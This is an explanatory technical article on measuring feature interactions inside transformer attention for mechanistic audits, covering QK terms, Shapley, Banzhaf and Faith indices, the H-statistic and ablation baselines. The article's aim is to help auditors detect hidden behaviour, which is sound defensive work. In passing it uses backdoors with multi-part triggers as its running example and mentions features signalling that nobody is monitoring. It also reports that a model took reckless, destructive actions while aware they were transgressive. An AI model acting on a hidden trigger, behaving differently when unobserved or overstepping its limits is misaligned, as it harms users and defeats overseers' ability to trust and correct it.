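# Measuring feature interactions inside attention for mechanistic audits of AI models

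## Attention, features and what counts as an interaction

Language models such as GPT and Claude are transformers, neural networks that take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. They alternate between attention layers and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs). An MLP processes each token separately, while an attention layer moves information between tokens through a set of attention heads. Each head distributes a fixed total of attention over the current token and those before it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain these networks by reverse-engineering their computation. Their methods have often traced what information a head moves without explaining why it attends to particular tokens.

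That gap matters to anyone who audits a model for dangerous behaviour. An auditor needs to know why the model looked at a particular token, and whether it would do something dangerous if another feature were present, such as a sign that nobody is monitoring the exchange. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) still list the first question as one that researchers struggle to answer.

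For example, given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) showed only that this "Sally" came from the earlier one, because its method held attention fixed. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examined the attention heads on the same prompt. The relevant heads combined a general tendency to attend to names with a specific tendency to attend to names of aunts and uncles. The researchers removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features from the "Sally" token, but only in the input those heads used to compute where to attend. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. The explanation therefore has to include what is represented at both the second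 "Aunt" and "Sally".

### From residual stream to attention weight

The standard notation comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. At token $t$, on entry to a given layer, it is the token's embedding $e_t$ plus everything that earlier layers $j$ have written there:

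$$x_t = e_t + \sum_j o_{j,t}$$

A head multiplies this vector by two learned matrices. One gives the query of the token that looks, the other the key of a token $s$ that it may look at:

$$q_t = W_Q\,x_t, \qquad k_s = W_K\,x_s$$

The attention score is their dot product, scaled by the square root of their length $d$:

$$S_{t,s} = \frac{q_t^\top k_s}{\sqrt d} = \frac{x_t^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_s}{\sqrt d}$$

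The softmax then turns the scores of all candidate tokens into attention weights, which are positive and add up to one:

$$A_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(S_{t,s})}{\sum_{r \le t} \exp(S_{t,r})}$$

Along the value path, two further matrices determine what the head copies from each token, and the weights determine how much of it arrives:

$$h_t = \sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\, W_O W_V\, x_s$$

Elhage and colleagues stress that an attention head's computation separates into a QK circuit ($W_Q$ and $W_K$), which determines where information comes from, and an OV circuit ($W_V$ and $W_O$), which determines what information is moved. A feature can therefore matter a great deal to one circuit and hardly at all to the other. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) acknowledges this as a weakness of its search, which assumed that features important to one circuit are also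 important to the other.

Everything later depends on the score being bilinear, which means it is linear in the key token's vector when the query token is fixed, and linear in the query token's vector when the key token is fixed. If each vector is a sum of parts, the score is exactly a sum of terms, one for each pair of a query part and a key part. Real architectures complicate this in two ways. Many models use rotary position embeddings, which make the linear map depend on the tokens' positions, and most normalise the residual stream before the head reads it. Kamath and colleagues treat the normalisation as a fixed linear map for the given prompt, and they expect the approach to extend to the common attention variants.

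### Features, sparse autoencoders and transcoders

The parts ought to mean something, and single neurons mostly do not, since one neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers use features instead: directions in the model's activations that each stand for one property of the text. The usual tool for finding them is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In the form that Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, use, up to notation,

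$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i a_i\, d_i$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that leaves most of the activations $a_i$ at zero, and $d_i$ is the direction that feature $i$ adds. When a feature is active at a token, it tilts that token's query in the next attention layer, and so changes what the position matches. It also tilts the token's key, and so changes how much attention later positions give it.

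A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it reads the input of an MLP layer and learns to reproduce that layer's output, so its features represent a step of computation rather than a state. Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer version, whose features can also write to all later MLP layers, and used it to replace the MLPs of an 18-layer model. The resulting model predicted the same next token as the original for about half of their test prompts. Transcoders work within a single token, however, so any influence between features at different tokens must pass through attention heads. The number of possible routes through those heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between the two features, which makes it impractical to work out what each head contributed. Kamath and colleagues therefore trained SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, so that each link between features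 crosses only one attention layer. They also tried two other ways of shortening the routes, but both produced larger reconstruction errors.

Neither tool reconstructs activations perfectly, and the error can contain what an auditor is looking for. Feature labels can also be wrong. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026) treats an automatically written feature name as a hypothesis to test on new examples and by intervening on the feature.

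### Interaction as a departure from additivity

Let $f$ be any number measured on the model, and take two features that may each be present or absent. Their interaction is

$$f(\text{both}) - f(\text{first only}) - f(\text{second only}) + f(\text{neither})$$

Suppose $f$ measures how strongly a model favours a harmful answer, and is 1 with neither feature, 3 with only the first, 2 with only the second and 9 with both. Separately, the features add 2 and 1. If their effects simply added, $f$ would be 4 with both features and the interaction would be zero. Since $f$ is 9, the interaction is 9 − 3 − 2 + 1 = 5.

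For three features $A$, $B$ and $C$ the signs alternate in the same way:

$$f(ABC) - f(AB) - f(AC) - f(BC) + f(A) + f(B) + f(C) - f(\text{none})$$

Suppose a model has a backdoor, a behaviour that occurs only in response to a particular trigger, and the trigger consists of three features. Let $f$ be 6 when all three are present and 0 otherwise. The third-order interaction is 6, but the interaction between any two features, measured with the third absent, is 0. An auditor who measured only pairs would therefore find no interactions.

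With $C$ present, though, the interaction between $A$ and $B$ is 6. A pair's interaction is therefore defined only once we specify the background, meaning what else is present. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) includes the background in its general formula and then averages over backgrounds. Other choices are possible, and the rules that specify them are called interaction indices.

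The sign of an interaction depends on whether it is calculated from the effects of components' presence, as in the definition above, or from the damage caused by removing them, as in many experiments. For pairs, the two conventions always give opposite signs. If a behaviour survives as long as at least one of two heads works, the interaction by the definition is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Removing either head alone does no damage and removing both does damage of 1, so the joint damage exceeds the sum of the separate damages by 1. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical language models, removed attention heads and MLP neurons separately and together, and it interprets joint damage above the sum as coupling and joint damage below it as redundancy. But the two interchangeable heads in the example are about as redundant as two heads can be, and their joint damage is above the sum.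 When both heads are needed, the joint damage is below the sum, because removing either one already does all the harm. The study found joint damage below the sum in one model, AlphaMed-8B, which is as consistent with pathways in series as with overlapping pathways.

### Three quantities called an interaction

Researchers apply the word to different choices of $f$, and results for one do not carry over to another.

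Take $f$ to be the attention score. A query-side feature with activation $a_i$ and a key-side feature with activation $a'_j$ then contribute the product

$$\frac{a_i\, a'_j\; d_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, d_j}{\sqrt d}$$

which this reference calls a QK term. If removing a feature means setting it to zero, with the normalisation held fixed, the four-term definition returns exactly this product, because everything else cancels. An auditor can compute it from weights and activations, without an experiment. Bilinearity also rules some things out: two features that both act only on the key side have no interaction in the score, and no three features have a third-order one.

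Neither exclusion holds after the softmax. Suppose two key-side features each add 2 to a token's score, which is otherwise 0, and there is one other token, also with score 0. The first token's attention weight is 0.50 with neither feature, 0.88 with either and 0.98 with both, so the interaction is −0.28 even though the features' contributions to the score are additive. If the other token's score is 4 instead, the weights become 0.02, 0.12 and 0.50, and the interaction becomes +0.28, although the two features are unchanged. A joint effect on the attention weight thus depends on every token that competes for attention, and someone has to derive it for each case or estimate it. Kamath and colleagues concede that their method, which decomposes scores, does not directly explain this competition.

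The remaining quantity is the joint effect on the model's output of removing several parts, often whole components. The best-studied case is a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which GPT-2, a small model from 2019, should complete with "Mary". Three heads do much of the copying of the right name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that removing all three shifts the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) examined ten heads on the same task pair by pair and found three that had almost no effect when tested alone but contributed clearly in pairs. Inspecting QK terms in the intact model would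 not measure either effect, because both arise from how later parts of the network respond to a removal.

Ma and colleagues have the most systematic measurements of how large such effects are for features, as opposed to heads. They kept or removed subsets of the 16 most active SAE features at one token and predicted the model's response to combinations they had not used for fitting. Across 18 pairings of model and behaviour, they ranked these unseen combinations with an average correlation of 0.978 using individual effects alone. Adding pairwise effects raised the average to 0.996, with some improvement in every setting, so interactions were real but mostly small. However, all 16 features were at the same token, so the experiment did not vary a query-side feature at one token together with a key-side feature at another, which is the combination that determines where a head attends.

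An audit can compute QK terms exactly and with little compute, but a large term may belong to a head whose attention doesn't affect what the model does. Safety depends on the joint effects of features on the output, but measuring these takes up to four runs of the model for each pair of features on every prompt.

### What a mechanistic audit is, and what stands in its way

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes alignment auditing as investigating AI systems for hidden or unintended behaviours. Some auditing methods search the training data, black-box methods use only conversation with the model, and white-box methods use its weights or activations; *AI Deception* (2025) discusses all three. A mechanistic audit uses white-box methods to find out whether a model has a hidden or dangerous behaviour.

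Some evidence suggests that examining a model's internals can reveal problems that other tests miss. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) manipulated concepts inside models and found substantial bias in their predictions, including in cases where input-output tests showed little. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was "aware that these actions are transgressive" as it took them. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, adds that black-box methods may be becoming less effective because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

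Measuring interactions for this purpose is difficult because there are so many of them. Ameisen and colleagues put the number of active features per token at around a hundred. With a hundred features on the query side and a hundred on the key side, one head has 10,000 QK terms for a single pair of tokens. The same 200 features form about 1.3 million triples.

The estimates are also noisy, because an interaction is a difference between several measurements and combines their errors. If the four values in a pair's interaction have independent errors of equal size, the result has twice the error of each, and a third-order interaction has 2.8 times. Interactions are also often smaller than the effects they are calculated from, which makes the relative error even larger. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* interpreted only its result for AlphaMed-8B, because nobody had replicated the others.

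Even if an auditor counts a model's interactions reliably and finds few, it is doubtful that this makes the model safer, since one three-part trigger is enough for a backdoor. It is also unclear whether this makes the model more legible, because the count depends partly on the dictionary of features. Ma and colleagues replaced their SAE features with rotated directions that spanned the same space and had the same sum. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the share of behaviour that individual effects failed to predict rose from about 2% to 12%, although the model itself was unchanged.

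Legible features don't guarantee a successful audit either. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 model organisms, models deliberately trained to have a known bad behaviour, and set an AI agent to find the hidden behaviour in each. Sparse autoencoders gave the agent little help, and its best tool was a black-box one. The agent ran on a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so a more capable investigator might get more out of the same features. Still, Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team, which developed the method of Kamath and colleagues, has over the past year moved away from trying to decompose models completely and towards work of more immediate use to safety. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), from that team's wider group, introduce a tool that translates an activation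 directly into a written description. It doesn't use a dictionary of features, so there are no feature interactions to count.

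## Choosing an interaction measure

The interaction between two features depends on which other features are present (the background), so giving each pair a single number requires a rule for choosing or combining backgrounds. Game theorists and statisticians have developed many such rules, called interaction indices, that auditors can use. But different indices give different results, sometimes even on whether a pair interacts at all, so a claim that a model has few interactions means little unless the auditor names the index used.

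Suppose the backdoor with a three-part trigger now outputs 1 when A, B and C are all present and 0 otherwise (a logical AND). A and B interact only when C is present, and the pair's interaction score is 0, 1/3, 1/2 or 1, depending on the measure.

### Indices that average over backgrounds

Let $v(S)$ be the output when the features in the set $S$ are present and all others are absent. The four-term difference for pairs and its counterparts for larger sets then fit into one formula, for a set $S$ against a background $T$ of other features:

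$$\Delta_S v(T) = \sum_{L\subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|L|}\, v(T\cup L)$$

The simplest choice is the empty background, which gives the Möbius coefficient $m(S) = \Delta_S v(\emptyset)$, known in economics as the Harsanyi dividend. These coefficients rebuild the function exactly, because $v(S)$ is the sum of $m(R)$ over all subsets $R$ of $S$. For the backdoor, the triple has coefficient 1 and every other subset has 0, which matches how an engineer would describe the backdoor. Computing one coefficient takes $2^{|S|}$ runs of the model, so a pair takes four and a triple takes eight. Computing all the coefficients for $n$ features takes $2^n$ runs.

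Other indices average over backgrounds. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, write a whole family of them as

$$\phi_S = \sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus S} p_{|T|}\,\Delta_S v(T)$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ features. The Banzhaf interaction index gives every background the same weight, $p = 1/2^{\,n-|S|}$. The Shapley interaction index gives every *size* of background the same total weight:

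$$p_{|T|} = \frac{1}{(n-|S|+1)\binom{n-|S|}{|T|}}$$

In the backdoor, A and B have only two possible backgrounds, with C and without it, so both indices give the pair 1/2, the average of 0 and 1.

The three pairs then add up to 3/2, although the output rose by only 1. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, object to this inflation and propose an index whose values always add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$. The user first picks a maximum order $k$. Sets smaller than $k$ receive their Möbius coefficient, and sets of size $k$ absorb everything of higher order:

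$$\phi_S = \frac{k}{n}\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus S} \frac{\Delta_S v(T)}{\binom{n-1}{|T|}}$$

With $k=2$, each pair in the backdoor scores 1/3 and each single feature scores 0. With $k=3$, each pair scores 0 and the triple scores 1. A pair's score therefore depends on $k$, the largest interaction size the user chose to measure.

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, criticise Shapley-Taylor for describing everything below the top order by the empty background alone. In their example, eleven people work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each contributes 1, and each pair loses 0.2 through friction, so a sensible pair score is about −0.2. Shapley-Taylor of order two gives 0 to every pair and every person. Their own index, Faith-Shap, gives pairs −0.191. It chooses the scores $E_T$, for sets of up to $\ell$ features, that best predict the output for all subsets:

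$$\min_E \sum_{S\subseteq N} \mu(S)\Big(v(S) - \sum_{T\subseteq S,\ |T|\le \ell} E_T\Big)^2, \qquad \mu(S) \propto \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

with an exact fit required for the empty and the full set. Giving all subsets equal weight instead, and dropping the exact fit, produces a sister index, Faith-Banzhaf.

For the backdoor with $\ell = 2$, Faith-Shap gives each pair 1/2 and each single feature −1/6, although no feature in the backdoor lowers the output. The negative scores offset the pair terms, which overshoot when only two features are present. A good second-order approximation can thus contain effects that the function doesn't have.

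### One curve behind the pair scores

The pair scores all summarise one curve, which makes them easier to compare. Suppose every other feature is present independently with probability $t$, and let $g(t)$ be the expected interaction of the pair. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) gives the Shapley interaction index as the unweighted average of $g(t)$ for $t$ between 0 and 1. Dhamdhere and colleagues derive Shapley-Taylor as an average that gives more weight to small $t$, and rewriting the formula of Tsai and colleagues in the same way gives an average with more weight on middle values of $t$. Deleting two features from an otherwise intact prompt, as most ablation experiments do, measures $g(1)$.

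For the backdoor, $g(t) = t$. Parity, or XOR, is 1 when an odd number of the three features are present, and a model needs something like it to follow stacked negations. For parity, the interaction between two features is −2 without the third and +2 with it, so $g(t) = 4t-2$.

| Measure for one pair | Weight along the curve | AND of three | Parity of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius coefficient | all at $t=0$ | 0 | −2 |
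| Shapley-Taylor, order 2 | $2(1-t)$ | 1/3 | −2/3 |
| Shapley interaction | equal everywhere | 1/2 | 0 |
| Banzhaf interaction | all at $t=1/2$ | 1/2 | 0 |
| Faith-Shap, order 2 | $6t(1-t)$ | 1/2 | 0 |
| Removal from the intact prompt | all at $t=1$ | 1 | 2 |

The Möbius coefficient finds no interacting pairs in the AND and three in the parity function. The Shapley interaction index finds the reverse.

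A zero can also result from strong effects that cancel. Suppose a behaviour needs at least two of three heads. Any two interact positively when the third is missing and are partly redundant when it is present, so $g(t) = 1-2t$, and the Shapley interaction index is 0 for every pair. Dhamdhere and colleagues show that the same cancellation occurs for majority functions of any size.

The choice of measure matters more for longer triggers. If the trigger has ten parts, a pair scores 1/9 on the Shapley interaction index, 1/45 on Shapley-Taylor and 1/256 on Banzhaf, while removing the pair from the intact prompt still gives 1. An auditor who has a prompt that sets off the behaviour should therefore start by removing pairs from it. But this method can't reveal an interaction with a feature that the prompt lacks.

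The choice of measure doesn't matter for the attention score itself. The score is bilinear, so the curve for a query-side and a key-side feature is flat, and with a zero baseline every measure in the table equals the QK term. The measures start to differ once the calculation includes the softmax and the later layers.

They also can't show whether a negative score means that two features substitute for each other or that one switches the other off. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) points out this ambiguity, whereas *TN-SHAP-G* interprets a negative score as redundancy. Two features that can each produce a harmful answer alone have an interaction of −1, just as two interchangeable heads do. If one feature produces the harmful answer and a sign of monitoring suppresses it, the interaction is also 0 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −1. Auditors are looking for this kind of suppression,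 and they can distinguish it from redundancy only by examining the four separate outputs.

### Fourier coefficients, and an error in a conversion table

Recent methods for language models often use a different basis. The Fourier coefficient of a set $T$ is

$$F(T) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{S\subseteq N} (-1)^{|S\cap T|}\, v(S)$$

The coefficient $F(T)$ compares the outputs for masks that keep an even number of the features in $T$ with those for masks that keep an odd number. The squared coefficients, excluding the constant $F(\emptyset)$, add up to the variance of the output over random masks, so each square is that set's contribution to the variance.

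Whether a function counts as sparse depends on the basis. In the Fourier basis, the AND of three features has eight nonzero coefficients, each of size 1/8, while parity has only two, the constant at 1/2 and the triple at −1/2. In the Möbius basis, AND has one nonzero coefficient and parity has seven: 1 for each single feature, −2 for each pair and 4 for the triple.

Even within the Möbius basis, the number of non-zero coefficients depends on whether the function is written in terms of features present or features removed. If the same three-feature AND is described by the damage from removing features, the damage is 1 when any feature is missing. That function has seven non-zero coefficients, +1 or −1 for each non-empty set. However, swapping presence and absence does not change the magnitudes of Fourier coefficients.

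Two search methods, SPEX and its successor ProxySPEX, work with Fourier coefficients and convert them to other indices afterwards. For the Banzhaf interaction index, the appendix of Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, lists the conversion as $-2F(T)$. This is right only for single features. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, derive the general rule:

$$\phi_T^{\text{Banzhaf}} = (-2)^{|T|}\,F(T)$$

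The AND function confirms this, since a pair has $F = 1/8$ and $4 \times 1/8 = 1/2$, the value found above by averaging over backgrounds. The entry in the ProxySPEX table would give −1/4. For any pair, its value is half the correct size and has the wrong sign, so cooperation looks like redundancy. Butler and colleagues' results don't seem to be affected, since they used the Fourier coefficients directly or converted them to Möbius coefficients, for which the table is correct.

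### How the indices perform on language models

Kang and colleagues tested how well scores from several indices predict a model's output when random parts of the input are missing. They report $R^2$, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. For a small sentiment classifier reading reviews of 16 to 31 words, the single-feature Banzhaf value reached 0.75. Among second-order indices, which also score pairs of features, Faith-Banzhaf reached 0.93 and Faith-Shap 0.89, but Shapley-Taylor reached only 0.46. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model answering questions about 8 to 15 sentences of text, second-order Faith-Banzhaf reached 0.63, while Faith-Shap scored −19.

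The test favours Faith-Banzhaf because it measures how well an index predicts the output under uniformly random masks, which is what Faith-Banzhaf optimises. Faith-Shap puts more weight on masks that keep almost everything or almost nothing. Still, the comparison shows that an index that divides up the output neatly may poorly predict the model's behaviour under intervention, and audits usually depend on such predictions.

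Auditors no longer have to choose an index early, because current software can compute several. The open-source library shapiq implements many of these indices, and Thies and colleagues built their estimator, ProxySHAP, on it. They run the model on a sample of masks, fit decision trees to the results and extract the interactions from the trees. The same runs can produce up to ten different indices, so reporting two or three takes little extra computation. Sampling is unavoidable for more than a few features. Thies and colleagues computed exact values by brute force only for up to 25 features, and 25 features already require 34 million masks.

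Most applications treat words, image patches or training examples as the interacting parts. *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024) measured Shapley-Taylor interactions between parts of the input on a language model's logits, the scores it gives to every possible next token. This yields a vector of interactions for each pair, which the study reduced to its length. The length is a reasonable summary of strength, but it discards the sign. Butler and colleagues came closer to studying attention by measuring interactions among 96 heads at a time, from three neighbouring layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the model's accuracy on history questions as the output. These interactions are between whole heads, not between the features that a head compares.

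### Averages over a dataset

All these indices treat a feature as on or off, usually for a single prompt. Statisticians more often want to know how much of a model's variation over a dataset is due to interactions, and their methods can handle features with graded activations. Functional ANOVA, which the *mlr Tutorial* (2016) describes in a version by Hooker, splits the model into a sum of functions of one variable, two variables and so on:

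$$f(x) = f_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(x_j,x_k) + \dots$$

Each function contains only what the lower-order ones leave unexplained. One way to estimate these functions is partial dependence, which holds the variables of interest fixed and averages the model's output over the values the other variables take in the data.

Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, built the H-statistic on this. Let $F_j$, $F_k$ and $F_{jk}$ be the partial dependence on one or both variables, shifted to have mean zero. Over $N$ data points,

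$$H_{jk}^2 = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^N \big[F_{jk}(x_{ij},x_{ik}) - F_j(x_{ij}) - F_k(x_{ik})\big]^2}{\sum_{i=1}^N F_{jk}(x_{ij},x_{ik})^2}$$

This is the fraction of the pair's joint effect that the two separate effects don't explain. Each value of $F_{jk}$ is itself an average over $N$ points, so a thousand prompts can require a million runs for a single pair.

Because the statistic averages over data, it changes when the data change. Suppose each part of the three-part trigger is present in half of the prompts, independently of the others. $H^2$ for a pair is then 0.33, and it rises to 0.82 for the same model if each part is present in only a tenth of the prompts. Friedman and Popescu also suggest dividing by the variance of the whole model, to measure how much an interaction matters overall. That version falls from 0.14 to 0.08 across the same change. Sparse autoencoder features are active on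 few tokens, so an auditor can expect the two versions to diverge in the same way.

For parity with each feature present half the time, the H-statistic is undefined. Fixing any two features leaves the average output at 1/2, so the numerator and denominator are both zero. *Supervised Machine Learning Techniques* (2020) similarly warns that in practice, when two variables hardly matter, both sums are tiny and $H$ can be large through instability alone. *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) reports a similar problem on simulated data, where the H-statistic missed the one true interaction and gave the highest rankings to two pairs of variables that had no effect in the function that generated the data.

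The denominator can also make $H$ too low. It still contains the separate effects of the two variables, as *REPID* (2022) shows, so a strong individual effect lowers $H$ even when the interaction stays the same. There is also no agreed threshold for a high value. Several descriptions give the range as 0 to 1, but *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) notes that $H$ can exceed 1. The upper limit holds when the variables are independent, which features of text rarely are.

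### Second derivatives

Derivatives can measure interactions without removing anything. The second derivative of the output with respect to two activations shows how the effect of one changes as the other grows, and a few extra passes through the network give it for one feature paired with all the others. However, it is a local measure. A network of ReLU units, which are linear on either side of zero, has a second derivative of zero almost everywhere, even though it can easily compute an AND.

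Integrated Hessians, a method by Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, deals with this by averaging along the straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the actual activations $x$. For two different features,

$$\Gamma_{ij} = (x_i-x_i')(x_j-x_j')\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 f\big(x'+\alpha\beta(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,d\alpha\,d\beta$$

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the method a continuous analogue of Shapley-Taylor, but the two give different values. If the three-part trigger is written as the product $x_1x_2x_3$ with a baseline of zero, the method assigns 2/9 of the effect to each pair, counting both orders of the two features, and 1/9 to each feature for an "interaction" with itself. For a product of two features, it assigns only half of the effect to the pair. It would therefore report half of each QK term in an attention score, whereas the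 ordinary second derivative multiplied by the two activations gives the full term.

### What counts as absent

Every measure that removes features needs a baseline. Consider a QK term that is simply the product of a query-side activation $a$ and a key-side activation $a'$. If removal means setting them to $a_0$ and $a'_0$, the interaction is

$$(a-a_0)(a'-a'_0)$$

With the head's weights fixed, the measured interaction still depends on the ablation method. If the query-side feature has an activation of 3 and the key-side feature has an activation of 2, zero ablation gives an interaction of 3 × 2 = 6. If their averages over the data are 1 and 0.5, mean ablation gives (3 − 1) × (2 − 0.5) = 3, and part of what zero ablation counted as interaction now counts as individual effects. Counterfactual ablation uses the activations from another prompt. If those are 5 and 0, the interaction is (3 − 5)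 × (2 − 0) = −4. If the query-side activation is 3 in both prompts, the interaction is 0 because that feature doesn't change.

Suppose an auditor studying the three-part trigger compares a prompt containing A, B and C with a counterfactual prompt containing only C. Since C is present throughout, A and B have an interaction of 1, and the trigger appears to have two parts. The measurement is correct, but the auditor would wrongly predict the behaviour on prompts that contain A and B without C.

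Zero is a natural baseline for sparse autoencoder features, which are inactive on most tokens and so usually have means close to zero. It is less natural for a whole attention head, whose output is almost never zero in normal operation. Butler and colleagues set heads to zero and then scaled up the remaining heads in the layer to compensate. This makes each head's contribution depend on how many other heads in the layer remain, which is itself an interaction. They report that interactions within a layer become more important in deeper layers. They rescaled heads in every layer they tested, so rescaling alone doesn't explain the increase, but it may have inflated the interactions they measured.

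Dhamdhere and colleagues mention several ways to replace a removed word, such as with a zero embedding or a token for unknown words. Other features can then be held fixed or allowed to change in response to the removal. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) uses a value function based on causal interventions, in which features that depend on the altered ones also change. In a transformer, this corresponds to removing a feature early and letting later layers recompute, rather than freezing them.

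### Correlated features and inputs the model never sees

Suppose two features are always present together in ordinary text. Then $x_1+x_2$, $2x_1x_2$ and $2x_1$ agree on every ordinary input, but the interaction is 2 in the second and 0 in the other two. The functions differ only when one feature is present without the other, which happens only if someone intervenes. Friedman and Popescu warn for this reason that low-order and high-order interactions are hard to tell apart among highly correlated variables. Partial dependence has the same weakness, and *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) notes that the H-statistic inherits it.

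Friedman and Popescu worried about mistaking an interaction that is only a quirk of the fitted model for a fact about the world. An auditor studies the model itself, so such an interaction is a real property of it, but it may or may not affect how the model behaves in use. Measures that remove half of all features at random, such as Banzhaf and the Fourier coefficients, depend most on artificial states, while removing a single pair of features from a real prompt stays closest to normal operation.

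But restricting an audit to combinations that occur in the available text would be a mistake, because a backdoor trigger may well be a combination that no test set contains. It is safer to report which backgrounds a score depends on, and to follow up a suspicious interaction by writing a real prompt that contains the combination.

The table assumes that the auditor has already fixed a baseline; $n$ is the number of features and $N$ the number of prompts.

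| Audit question | Measure | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which feature pairs raise this head's attention score? | QK term | a formula, no extra runs | the head may not affect the output |
| Does this bad answer depend on two features together? | removing them from the intact prompt | 4 runs per pair | misses features the prompt lacks |
| Does an exact combination trigger the behaviour? | Möbius coefficient | $2^s$ runs for a set of $s$ features | a baseline that shares part of the trigger hides that part |
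| How much of the output does each pair account for? | Shapley-Taylor or Faith-Shap | $2^n$ runs, or a sample | scores change with the maximum order |
| Which few terms predict the model when parts are missing? | Fourier coefficients or Faith-Banzhaf | $2^n$ runs, or a sample | long triggers almost vanish |
| How much do two features interact across a dataset? | H-statistic | up to $N^2$ runs per pair | rare, weak or correlated features distort it |
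| Which pairs deserve a closer look? | second derivatives | a few passes per feature | blind to switches away from the current activations |

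## Reading feature pairs from the attention score

For one attention head and one pair of tokens, an auditor can list every pair of features that contributes to the attention score and exactly how much each pair contributes. Ge, Zhu and colleagues did this for GPT-2 in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) by multiplying out the score. Kamath and colleagues developed the idea into QK attribution, a procedure for explaining why Claude 3.5 Haiku attends where it does.

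In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic had earlier tried to learn the interacting pairs directly. They trained features in which each query-side feature could interact with only one key-side feature. This would have given short explanations, but with one-dimensional features they struggled to match the real attention patterns closely while using few features. QK attribution instead uses features that an SAE has already learned from the residual stream, and lets any query-side feature interact with any key-side feature. Its explanations are longer, but the pairs' contributions add up to the attention score.

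### Multiplying out the score

The SAE writes the residual stream at the query token $t$ and the key token $s$ as a sum of active features, a bias $b$ that is the same at every token, and an error $e$, which is whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct:

$$x_t = \sum_i a_i\, d_i + b + e_t, \qquad x_s = \sum_j a'_j\, d_j + b + e_s$$

Let $M$ stand for $W_Q^\top W_K/\sqrt d$. Substituting both sums into the score $x_t^\top M x_s$ gives

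$$S_{t,s} = \sum_{i,j} a_i a'_j\, d_i^\top M d_j + \sum_i a_i\, d_i^\top M b + \sum_j a'_j\, b^\top M d_j + b^\top M b + R$$

The double sum contains the QK terms. The next three pieces involve the bias, and $R$ contains all the terms that involve an error on either side. Kamath and colleagues compute all the terms, sort them by size, and show the labels of the query-side and key-side features next to each other.

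Suppose two features are active on each side and the bias and error are zero. The query-side activations are 2 and 1, the key-side activations are 3 and 1, and the four weights $d_i^\top M d_j$ are 0.5, 0.1, 0 and 0.4.

| | Key-side feature 1 (activation 3) | Key-side feature 2 (activation 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Query-side feature 1 (activation 2) | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3.0 | 2 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.2 |
| Query-side feature 2 (activation 1) | 1 × 3 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 |

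The terms sum to 3.6, and one pair of features contributes 3.0 of that, or 83%. Removing query-side feature 1 would lower the score by the whole top row, 3.2, so ablating one feature does not measure one QK term. To isolate the pair's 3.0, an auditor needs to measure the score with both features, with each one alone, and with neither. The score is 3.6 with both, 0.6 with only the query-side feature, 0.4 with only the key-side feature, and 0.4 with neither, so the pair's term is 3.6 − 0.6 − 0.4 + 0.4 = 3.0.

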